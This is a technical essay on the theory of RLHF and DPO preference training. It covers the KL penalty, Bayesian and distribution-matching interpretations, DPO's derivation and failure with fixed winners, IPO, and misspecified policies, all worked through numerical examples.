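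Even when the limit works, it only reduces the harm from a wrong reward. Suppose the raters have misjudged answer C, and its true reward is −1. The reference policy then has a true average reward of 0.2, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ has 0.04, and a policy that always gives C has −1. The penalty prevents most of the loss, but training still makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and argue for improving the reward itself.

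In 2025, two teams trained models to reason at length with no KL penalty. One used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a reward model trained on human preferences, so dropping the penalty there fits the view that the penalty guards against a bad reward. The other argued more generally that a large divergence from the starting model is fine if it supports better reasoning.

If the penalty's only purpose is to limit drift, the exact objective matters less. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports Gao and colleagues' finding that, at the same KL divergence, an explicit penalty increases the learned reward but not the true reward. Stopping training at a KL threshold would then work about as well, though the resulting policy need not be $\pi^*$ for any $\beta$.

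### A Bayesian update

Another argument for the penalty is that, without it, the best policy gives the highest-reward answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it is separate from reward error, because even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that wrote only the single best text. They cite work in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where training on reward alone made the output less fluent or less varied. They concede that someone who wants a summary may care only about the best one, but add that a full distribution lets a developer measure how uncertain the model is.

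Their alternative treats the reference policy as a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing some evidence. Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying each probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the evidence is that a response is good, and this has probability $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ for response $y$, then Bayes' rule gives $\pi^*$ exactly. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards cannot be positive. Any rewards with an upper limit can be made to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from all of them leaves the optimum unchanged.

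In the example, subtracting 2 from each reward gives −2, −1 and 0, and at $\beta = 1$ the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. A filter that accepted drafts from the reference policy with these probabilities would keep 13.5 per cent of the As, 36.8 per cent of the Bs and every C. About 29 per cent of all drafts would pass, and the proportions of A, B and C among them would be 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, as before.

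In some cases, $\pi^*$ is literally a Bayesian update of the reference policy. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi^*$ is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The Bayesian reading of RLHF requires the reward to be the log-probability of some event, but a Bradley-Terry reward is not the log-probability of any obvious one.

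If the reference policy writes a very large batch of drafts and a rater picks one by Luce's rule, the rater's picks follow $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 1$. Luce's rule extends Bradley-Terry to many options by making the chance of picking each draft proportional to $e^{r}$. So at $\beta = 1$, RLHF trains the model to imitate a person choosing from the model's own drafts, including the person's mistakes. At $\beta = 0.1$, it trains the model to imitate someone with a tenth of the noise. That may well be a better target, but the comparisons give no reason to prefer $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.5 or 0.01.

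Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little guidance on settings of this kind. They also say it doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. The formula for $\pi^*$ does give this relation for small changes from the reference policy. If $V$ is the variance of the reward under the reference policy and $\beta$ is large, the reward rises by about $V/\beta$ and the divergence is about $V/2\beta^2$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2V\cdot\mathrm{KL}}$. In the example, $V$ is 0.45, and at $\beta = 1$ this square-root approximation gives a gain of 0.52, while the true gain is 0.56. This is a partial explanation at best, because a model in the middle of training need not be the optimum for any $\beta$.

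### The closest match to a target

The identity $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ supports a third reading, also from Korbak and colleagues. Maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$, so RLHF can be described without mentioning reward maximisation: the developer chooses a target distribution and trains the model to match it as closely as possible. In the example, at $\beta = 1$, always answering C has a divergence of 1.07 from the target, so its score is $0.77 - 1.07 = -0.30$. This agrees with the direct calculation, a reward of 2 minus a penalty of $\ln 10$.

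The direction of the KL divergence matters when a network cannot match the target exactly. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses. It penalises the policy heavily for writing things the target almost never writes, and more lightly for leaving out some of what the target would write. Forward KL averages over the target's responses and has the opposite effect. A developer who cares more about avoiding bad answers than about covering every good one has some reason to choose reverse KL.

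Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage is separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it. For example, someone who wants a chatbot never to swear could delete every text with a swear word from the reference distribution and rescale the rest, and no finite reward produces exactly that target. They also argue that RLHF works because it matches a distribution. Their reasons are that reward maximisation without matching degenerates, while a method that matches a target by forward KL, without reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's.

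That is a fair argument for thinking in terms of targets, but it doesn't support this particular target. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ is one choice among many. Korbak and colleagues call it the standard approach and acknowledge that there are others.

### The circularity objection

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that the RLHF objective has no known justification in learning theory. Researchers have proved many results about how quickly various algorithms converge, but mostly to the optimum of the RLHF objective itself, with the true reward in place of the learned one. The paper calls this a tautology. It adds that "the problem definition of alignment does not involve rewards at all", since raters supply only comparisons.

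The work of Huang, Li and colleagues on imperfect reward models is typical. They prove that a policy learned from enough comparisons approaches $\pi^*$ for the true reward, and they measure how far it falls short with the penalised objective, treating $\beta$ as a given constant.

The charge of circularity about the penalty does not apply to all of the theory. Huang, Zhan and colleagues measure success by true expected reward, with no penalty, and use the penalty only to cope with incomplete data. They still assume that expected reward is the right goal, and under that goal the ideal policy gives its single best answer every time.

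*Beyond RLHF* makes a more specific complaint, a dilemma about $\beta$. Statisticians often add a penalty to steady an estimate when data are scarce, and shrink it as data accumulate. If the KL penalty is of this kind, $\beta$ should go to zero as the number of comparisons grows without limit, and the model ends up in the bottom row of the table, with one answer to each prompt. If $\beta$ stays fixed, the model never fully learns the preferences in the comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives the best answer to some question once in a million attempts, and raters prefer it to the usual answers 99.3 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 5. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy gives that answer about once in 6,700 attempts, however many comparisons are collected.

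The paper illustrates the problem with a toy experiment, which assumes that an ideal model's probabilities can be recovered from raters' choices, with raters favouring a response more strongly the more often the ideal model would produce it. The experiment used a vocabulary of ten and random distributions for both the ideal model and the reference. As the dataset grew, RLHF's distance from the ideal model levelled off above zero, even with the best $\beta$ for each dataset size.

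In the three-answer example, under the simplest version of the assumption, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 mean that the ideal model gives A, B and C with probabilities proportional to 1, $e$ and $e^2$, which are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The RLHF optimum also includes the reference policy's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as factors, and no $\beta$ cancels them. The closest match, at a $\beta$ of about 0.51, leaves a KL divergence of about 0.003, which is small in this example but doesn't shrink with more data.

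This is convincing if one accepts the assumption about what raters reveal, but it isn't obvious that one should. Even if raters strongly prefer one of two good names for a café, an ideal assistant would not necessarily suggest that name more often in the same proportion. Someone who thinks the reference policy's habits should count for something would not consider the remaining distance an error.

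### What a permanent $\beta$ could mean

The dilemma matters only if the penalty exists to make up for scarce data, which it doesn't in the Bayesian reading. Collecting more comparisons improves the estimate of the reward, so any penalty used in fitting the reward model should fade as comparisons accumulate. But the likelihood $e^{r/\beta}$ doesn't contain the number of comparisons, so $\beta$ is part of the definition of the target and has no reason to shrink. Whoever chose that target then has to explain what $\beta$ stands for.

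The penalty could represent a preference for variety. Huang, Li and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping $\beta$ above zero, since pure reward maximisation favours policies that nearly always give the same answer. But variety is a property of many answers together. Someone who asks once for a café name gains nothing because the model might have suggested another, and someone who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms never strictly prefers a gamble between answers to the best answer in it. Variety is valuable when a thousand people ask and should not all get the same name, or when one person asks for ten suggestions. Raters who compare single answers cannot express a preference for it.

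A wish for variety also supports only part of the penalty, which splits into two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how spread out the policy is, so this term rewards variety. The other term rewards answers that the reference policy already found likely. With the entropy term alone and $\beta$ at 1, the example gives 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, the same distribution that the assumption in *Beyond RLHF* treats as ideal. The bonus for familiar answers raises A to 0.279 and needs a separate defence. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that the reference model has learned from far more text than the preference data contain, so staying near it protects general knowledge that the comparisons don't cover. This is plausible for facts and fluency, but less so for habits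 that the developer set out to change, which the penalty also protects.

$\beta$ could instead represent lasting distrust of the reward. More comparisons do not correct mistakes that raters share or stakes that are misjudged, as with the drug dose. A developer who expects such errors has good reason to keep $\beta$ above zero however large the dataset becomes. But the right value then depends on how large the errors are and how they vary between prompts, and the developer cannot learn either from further comparisons by the same raters. Estimating it would take an outside check, such as having experts examine what the model writes at several values of $\beta$.

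Raters could in principle help to set $\beta$, as far as variety is concerned, by comparing batches of answers. For example, a rater could compare ten answers from the policy at $\beta = 1$ with ten from the policy at $\beta = 0.5$. By preferring one batch, the rater would express a view about the whole distribution, which raters cannot do by choosing between two single answers.

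## How DPO removes the reward model

The formula for the optimal policy turns a reward into a policy. DPO inverts the formula, so that a policy determines the reward it would be optimal for. A developer can then search directly for the policy whose reward best explains the raters' choices, without training a reward model first.

### The derivation

The derivation starts from the rearranged formula for $\pi^*$, which gives the reward in terms of the policy. For a single prompt, with $x$ left out to shorten the notation, it is

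$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The first term is the implicit reward of $\pi^*$. The second is constant for each prompt, but nobody can compute it for a language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible responses of exactly 200 tokens.

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and subtracting the expression for $y'$ from the expression for $y$ removes $\beta\log Z$, which appears in both:

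$$r(y) - r(y') = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\right]$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with $x$ written out again, gives

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

The reward no longer appears, and the only unknown on the right is $\pi^*$. The last step treats this equation as a statistical model, with a trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, and chooses the $\pi$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of each choice's probability under this model, averaged over the data.

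The cancellation works for any choice model in which only differences in reward matter, not just the logistic one. Rafailov and colleagues derive it for raters who rank several responses at once.

Searching over policies instead of rewards loses nothing that could be learned from the comparisons. If we use the implicit reward of any policy $\pi$ as the reward, the products $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ are the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$. These add up to 1, so $Z(x)$ is 1 and $\pi$ is the RLHF optimum for that reward. In the example with three answers and $\beta$ at 1, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 become implicit rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is lower by $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.77, so the gaps between them stay the same.

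### Why the optima coincide

Suppose raters compare $y$ with $y'$ many times and pick $y$ with probability $p$. Write $g$ for the policy's implicit reward gap, the implicit reward of $y$ minus that of $y'$. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$\ell(g) = -p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

As in the maximum likelihood calculation for a reward model, this is lowest only when $\sigma(g) = p$. If the choices follow Bradley-Terry, $p$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, so the best gap is the true difference in reward. The derivation shows that $\pi^*$ produces this gap on every pair, so it minimises the DPO loss whatever mix of pairs the data contain.

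No other policy does equally well if a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. A rival $\tilde\pi$ would have to reproduce the true reward difference on every pair that raters compare. Because the chain links all the responses, the implicit reward of $\tilde\pi$ must then equal $r(x,y) + c(x)$ for some constant $c(x)$, which gives $\tilde\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{c(x)/\beta}$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ must equal $1/Z(x)$, so $\tilde\pi = \pi^*$.

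In the example, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model pick C over B with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73.1 per cent. The reference policy makes B three times as likely as C, so at $\beta = 1$ the implicit reward gap is $\ln(\pi(C)/\pi(B)) + \ln 3$. In the middle column below, the loss is lowest when this gap is 1.

| $\pi(C)/\pi(B)$ | Implicit reward gap | Loss if raters pick C 73.1% of the time | Loss if raters always pick C |
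|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 (reference policy) | 0 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| 0.906 | 1 | 0.5822 | 0.3133 |
| 1 | 1.099 | 0.5831 | 0.2877 |
| 2.46 | 2 | 0.6648 | 0.1269 |
| 7,342 | 10 | 2.6895 | 0.00005 |

A gap of 1 means $\pi(C)/\pi(B) = e/3 = 0.906$, the same ratio that RLHF gives. The same calculation for B and A gives $\pi(B)/\pi(A) = e/2 = 1.359$. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, these ratios give 0.279 for A, 0.379 for B and 0.343 for C, which is the RLHF optimum.

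RLHF and DPO have the same optimum even when raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove this for any pattern of choices, as long as the reward model's loss has a finite minimum. A reward's loss in reward modeling equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy, so the optimal policy for the best reward also minimizes the DPO loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, extend the result to other losses, provided the RLHF reward model uses the same one.

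This generality makes the equality less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75 per cent of the time, and compare the three pairs equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so RLHF and DPO both return the reference policy, even though raters had a clear preference in every pair. Removing the reward model leaves the optimum unchanged, so DPO inherits any fault in the choice model.

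### The conditions

The proof that DPO reaches the RLHF optimum for the raters' true reward uses these conditions:

- Choices follow Bradley-Terry, and they vary. If B has some chance of beating C, the data must contain B's wins in the right proportion.
- RLHF and DPO use the same $\beta$ and the same reference policy.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and all rewards are finite. Otherwise some of the logarithms are undefined or infinite.
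- Comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt.
- The network can represent $\pi^*$, which a real one may be unable to do.
- The data are unlimited, and training reaches the exact minimum.

If raters in the example compared only C and B, with no comparison connecting them to A, the DPO loss would fix their ratio at 0.906 but leave A's probability unconstrained. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.052 and 0.048 would have the same loss as the RLHF optimum. Azar and colleagues give a similar example in which infinitely many policies are equally good. Most real datasets have one pair per prompt, so the loss doesn't constrain the other possible responses. Even the two compared responses can both become less likely as long as their ratio is right. How a network treats the responses nobody compared depends on how it generalises.

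Using the same reference policy can also be awkward in practice. Rafailov and colleagues trained on 170,000 dialogues whose responses came from an unknown model, so they had no natural reference. They made one by fine-tuning another model on the chosen responses. This brings the reference closer to the data, but the preferences then affect the optimum twice, through the reference and through the DPO loss.

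The three-answer example shows the size of the effect. If pairs of responses are sampled from the original reference policy, the chosen responses are A, B and C in proportions 0.471, 0.369 and 0.160. Using these proportions as the reference with $\beta$ at 1 gives an optimum of 0.178, 0.378 and 0.444, so C's share of the optimum rises from 0.343 to 0.444 although the rewards haven't changed. RLHF with the same substitute reference would have the same optimum, so the two methods still agree, but on a different policy than they would with the original reference.

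### When the same response always wins

With sampled choices, the DPO loss has a finite minimum because raters sometimes pick B over C. When they pick C, the update widens the gap $g$ between C and B with a strength proportional to $1-\sigma(g)$, and when they pick B, it narrows the gap with a strength proportional to $\sigma(g)$. If raters pick C 73.1 per cent of the time, the updates cancel on average at a gap of 1, where the widening updates have strength 0.269 and the narrowing updates have strength 0.731.

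If C always wins, no term in the loss penalizes a wider gap, so the loss has no minimum. The last column of the table keeps falling, and the loss approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity, where B's probability is zero relative to C's. This is true for every $\beta$, because dividing an infinite gap by $\beta$ still leaves an infinite change in the log-probabilities. Azar and colleagues made this objection to DPO. It is serious because $\beta$ is supposed to control how far the policy moves from the reference.

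$\beta$ still matters if training stops early. Suppose a developer stops when the loss on the pair reaches 0.01, a gap of about 4.6. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have then grown by a factor of about $10^{20}$ if $\beta$ is 0.1, 100 if it is 1, and 1.6 if it is 10. $\beta$ and the stopping point together limit how far the policy moves, and the objective no longer determines where it should end up.

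This can happen even when raters disagree. Azar and colleagues point out that if people prefer one response 80 per cent of the time, a handful of comparisons can still all go the same way. Three comparisons would all favour that response about half the time, and a pair usually gets only one comparison, which is always unanimous. The loss on the actual dataset may therefore have no finite minimum even when the population loss has one.

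Azar and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 responses that raters like equally, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 random comparisons. The correct result is to leave the reference policy unchanged. DPO instead concentrated the probability on a few responses that happened to win, and lowered the probability of some that happened to lose to as little as $e^{-57}$. Raising $\beta$ hardly helped. In another simulation, with 100 responses, DPO did approach the correct policy as the number of comparisons grew, as the proof of equal optima predicts.

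These simulations give each response its own adjustable probability, so the model can't generalize from one response's win to similar responses. A language model learns from similar pairs together, as a reward model does, so pairs in which the weaker response wins can limit the gap. The size of this effect depends on the network and the data, and the simulations don't test it.

In principle, RLHF has the same problem, because a reward model trained on the same fixed winners would also need an infinite reward gap to fit them perfectly. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty work. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on how developers usually train reward models, and RLHF would lose the advantage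 if they trained the reward model to convergence.

Some evidence suggests that DPO can work when the same response always wins a given pair. DPO outperformed PPO in the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, where the sentiment classifier also labelled the training pairs, so the more positive continuation always won. However, the comparison used checkpoints from throughout training, at values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5. It shows that DPO passes through good policies during training, but the objective may still have no good endpoint.

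### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry reward, which grows without limit as a preference approaches certainty. They replace it with a response's win rate, the probability that a rater prefers the response to a random one from the collection that supplied the comparisons. A win rate is always between 0 and 1. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average win rate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

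The optimum has the usual form, with the win rate $w(y)$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

As with DPO, one can work backwards from this formula to a loss on recorded pairs. If $g$ is the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

The target of one half comes from counting each comparison in both orders. In one order the outcome is 1, because the first response won, and the squared error is $(g-1)^2$. In the other order the outcome is 0, and the squared error is $g^2$. Their sum is smallest at $g = 1/2$. Tang and colleagues write the target as 1, which rescales $\beta$, so $\beta$ values from the two papers are not interchangeable.

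IPO's squared loss penalises overshooting, so its optimum is finite. If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, the optimal probability of the winner is $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.993 with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.622 with $\beta$ at 1 and 0.512 with $\beta$ at 10. DPO would eventually give the winner a probability of 1 in all three cases. In the simulation with 1,000 equally good responses, IPO stayed close to the uniform policy with a large $\beta$, but it overfitted too with a small one.

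IPO and DPO estimate different things, even when raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly. In the three-answer example, if raters compare drafts from the reference policy, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.393, 0.616 and 0.798, which are unevenly spaced even though the rewards are evenly spaced. At $\beta = 1$, the IPO optimum gives the answers probabilities of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. This is much closer to the reference than the RLHF optimum is, because win rates have a narrower range than rewards. Win rates also depend on the mix of drafts being compared. If the drafts contained equal numbers of A, B and C, the gap between C and B would grow from 0.182 to 0.204 with the same rater preferences.

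The change reduces one problem with Bradley-Terry rewards but doesn't remove it. For a single pair in which raters pick the better response with probability $p$, the best IPO gap is $p - 1/2$. In the earlier example of the typo and the drug dose, the gaps are 0.49 and 0.10, so fixing the typo is still worth about five times as much as fixing the dose, compared with eleven times under Bradley-Terry.

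Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems, and its advantage on language models is less clear. Tang and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and related losses performed about equally well at summarisation once they had tuned $\beta$ for each. Bounding the reward fixes a defect in the objective, but a well-chosen $\beta$ and stopping point may already hide it in ordinary training.

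### Must the optimum agree with the raters?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a more far-reaching claim. They argue that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives every human-preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, this requires

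$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

When the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the KL penalty can outweigh the reward and the condition fails. Yang and colleagues say that DPO then optimises for an advantage relative to the reference policy, whereas RLHF optimises its stated objective.

The three-answer example violates the condition. People prefer C to B, but the left side is $\ln(0.1/0.3) = -1.10$ and the right side is −1. So the RLHF optimum makes C less likely than B, and the DPO loss for sampled choices is still lowest at that policy. The claim is therefore false for Bradley-Terry choices with unlimited data, the setting in which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

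The mistake is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum and make the preferred response slightly more likely and the rejected one slightly less. They calculate that this lowers the DPO loss and conclude that the RLHF optimum cannot be the DPO optimum, but their calculation includes only the records in which the preferred response won. In the example, making C as likely as B lowers the loss on C's wins from 0.3133 to 0.2877 but raises the loss on B's wins from 1.3133 to 1.3863. The average loss, weighted by how often each response wins, rises from 0.5822 to 0.5831.

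The calculation also never uses the fact that the condition is violated. The same small change would lower the loss on the winning records even if the condition held, so the argument would also show that the optima differ in that case. But according to the other half of the theorem, the optima agree when the condition holds. Yang and colleagues prove that half using a different kind of data, assuming that the choices are sampled from Bradley-Terry.

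A note before the proofs contains a partial concession that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the RLHF optimum prefers the chosen response. According to the note, the conflict arises because DPO's optimum lies at an infinite gap. Azar and colleagues had already described this fixed-winner failure.

For data with fixed winners, whether RLHF and DPO agree depends on where RLHF gets its reward. If RLHF uses a finite reward from another source, its optimum is finite and DPO's is not, so the methods disagree on every pair, including pairs that satisfy the condition. If RLHF trains a reward model that fits the same fixed winners perfectly, that reward also diverges. In either case, we can't use the condition to tell whether the methods agree.

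The condition does identify a pair on which the reference policy outweighs the reward, and this affects both methods. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that RLHF would also favour the rejected response in such a case, and call this the correct trade-off for RLHF's objective. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference but still favour the rejected response. When the condition fails strictly, as it does for C and B, the RLHF optimum is in that space.

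They estimate that 45.5 per cent of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta$ at 0.1. This is less alarming than it looks, because the average reward difference divided by $\beta$ was only 0.20, which means an average reward gap of 0.02. If the rewards were on the Bradley-Terry scale, raters would pick the better response only 50.5 per cent of the time, so the rewards were probably on a different scale. The log-probability ratios under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 46.69. Differences that large are normal between long texts because each extra token lowers a response's probability. An excellent policy can therefore give a long good answer less probability than a short bad one.

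Yang and colleagues also trained models from reference policies they had deliberately damaged by fine-tuning them on rejected responses from 20 to 40 per cent of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot answers, DPO's length-corrected win rate was between 15 and 17 per cent. Their own method, which adds a margin in favour of the chosen response, scored between 24 and 28 per cent. This is good evidence that DPO inherits the faults of a bad reference policy and that a margin can help overcome them. The experiment did not include RLHF, so it doesn't show that DPO and RLHF have different optima. RLHF's optimum multiplies the same damaged probabilities by the same factor.

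## When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

The DPO derivation assumes that the probability of each possible response can be chosen freely. A real network computes those probabilities from a fixed set of parameters. Even 8 billion parameters are far fewer than the possible 200-token responses to a single prompt, so a model of that size can represent only a small fraction of possible policies. If it cannot represent $\pi^*$, RLHF and DPO must both produce some other policy, and they generally produce different ones.

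Counting parameters doesn't prove that a network can't represent $\pi^*$. The ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the reward, not an arbitrary table, so a network that can represent the reference policy might also represent $\pi^*$. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exceptions, using rewards that only mark a text as passing or failing a check. With a very small $\beta$, the ideal policy is the reference policy with the failing texts removed. For some ordinary language models and simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match this filtered distribution. Such a model would have to compute, at every token, how likely each continuation is to pass, which can be much harder than checking a finished text. This limit applies equally to RLHF and DPO.

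### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out where DPO ends up in this situation. Suppose raters follow Bradley-Terry exactly and the comparisons are unlimited. The average DPO loss on a pair then has two parts. One is the randomness in the raters' own choices, which no policy can change. The other is the KL divergence between the raters' choice probability and the policy's. Minimising the loss therefore means solving

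$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(g_\theta(x,y,y')\big)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $g_\theta$ is the policy's implicit reward gap, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times raters compared $y$ with $y'$. Each KL term compares two coin tosses, one with the raters' odds and one with the policy's.

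Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection. In a space with one axis for each response, the true reward is a single point, and the implicit rewards of all the policies the network can produce form a thin surface. DPO returns the point on that surface closest to the true reward. If the true reward lies on the surface, every KL term can be zero at once, so it does not matter which pairs raters compared most often. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the number of comparisons for each pair determines the compromise.

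### Three responses and one parameter

Their example has one prompt and three responses, which I'll call Good, Best and Poor, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, which makes all three equally likely. A positive $\theta$ makes Good more likely and Best less likely, and a negative $\theta$ does the opposite.

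The implicit reward of Good exceeds that of Poor by $\beta\theta$. The true difference is 1, so with $\beta = 10$, matching it requires $\theta = 0.1$. The implicit reward of Best exceeds that of Poor by $-\beta\theta$, so matching the true difference of 2 requires $\theta = -0.2$. Matching the true difference of 1 between Best and Good requires $\theta = -0.05$. No single $\theta$ matches all three differences, so DPO's answer depends on the mix of comparisons. The table shows the results for different mixes with $\beta = 10$ and unlimited data.

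| Policy | $\theta$ | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons Good against Poor | 0.100 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, 50 of Good against Poor for every 5 of each other pair | 0.040 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons Best against Poor | −0.200 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
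| RLHF with the true reward, same one-parameter policy | −0.053 | 1.018 | 1.009 |
| Ideal policy, which the one-parameter policy cannot match | | 1.067 | 1.033 |

When nearly all the comparisons are between Good and Poor, DPO correctly learns that Good is better than Poor. This policy can only represent that preference by raising $\theta$, which also makes Best the least likely of the three responses. Expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968. RLHF over the same policy family lowers $\theta$ instead, which raises expected reward to 1.018.

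More data can't fix this, because the table already assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model and an exact minimum of the loss. Extra comparisons in the same proportions would only bring the estimate of $\theta$ closer to 0.1. The reference policy isn't missing any responses either, since it gives each one a probability of a third.

The policy that best fits the choices also need not be the one closest to the ideal. The identity $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ gives the DPO policy at $\theta = 0.1$ a KL divergence of 0.0098 from $\pi^*$, four times that of the RLHF policy and three times that of the untrained reference. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies this mismatch as an obstacle to a general theory. Its guarantees assume that the network can represent the ideal policy. Without that assumption, they would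 need a further condition, roughly that the fit to the choices gets worse in proportion to the policy's distance from the ideal.

The example depends on a lopsided dataset. If the other two pairs are equally common, comparisons of Good with Poor must outnumber each of them by about 3.6 to 1 before DPO does worse than the reference policy. If the pairs were sampled from this uniform reference policy, all three would be equally common, and DPO would do almost as well as RLHF.

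More generally, $\sigma$ is nearly a straight line over the relevant range if developers sample the pairs from the reference policy, $\beta$ is large, and the differences in reward are small. DPO and RLHF then both reduce to the same least-squares fit of the reward, even when the network can't represent $\pi^*$. The risk that they give different results is greater when the responses come from other models, as they often do in public preference datasets, or when someone has selected which pairs to label.

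### Why exact RLHF cannot do worse than the reference

RLHF chooses the best policy the network can produce, and the reference policy is one of the candidates. The reference has no KL penalty, so its score is just its expected reward. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that RLHF selects, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$$

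The penalty is never negative, so the expected reward of $\hat\pi$ is at least that of the reference. This holds for any network design if the optimisation is exact, but only for the reward that RLHF optimises. In practice that is the reward model's estimate, and a policy can score higher than the reference on the estimate but lower on the true reward.

In the one-parameter example, RLHF's advantage in the table comes from a reward model that can represent preferences that the policy cannot. Suppose instead that the reward model is as restricted as the policy and can only give Good, Best and Poor rewards of $w$, $-w$ and 0. Trained almost entirely on comparisons of Good with Poor, it learns $w = 1$. RLHF then maximises a reward that ranks Best last, and its optimum is $\theta = 0.1$, the same as DPO's.

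### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response. These numbers let the loss fit the raters' choices without distorting the policy. Without restrictions, the loss could fit every choice by adjusting $\delta$ alone, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only combinations of $\delta$ values that would not change RLHF's optimum if added to the reward.

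For large $\beta$, RLHF's optimum is close to the reference, and one can calculate it from local slopes:

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

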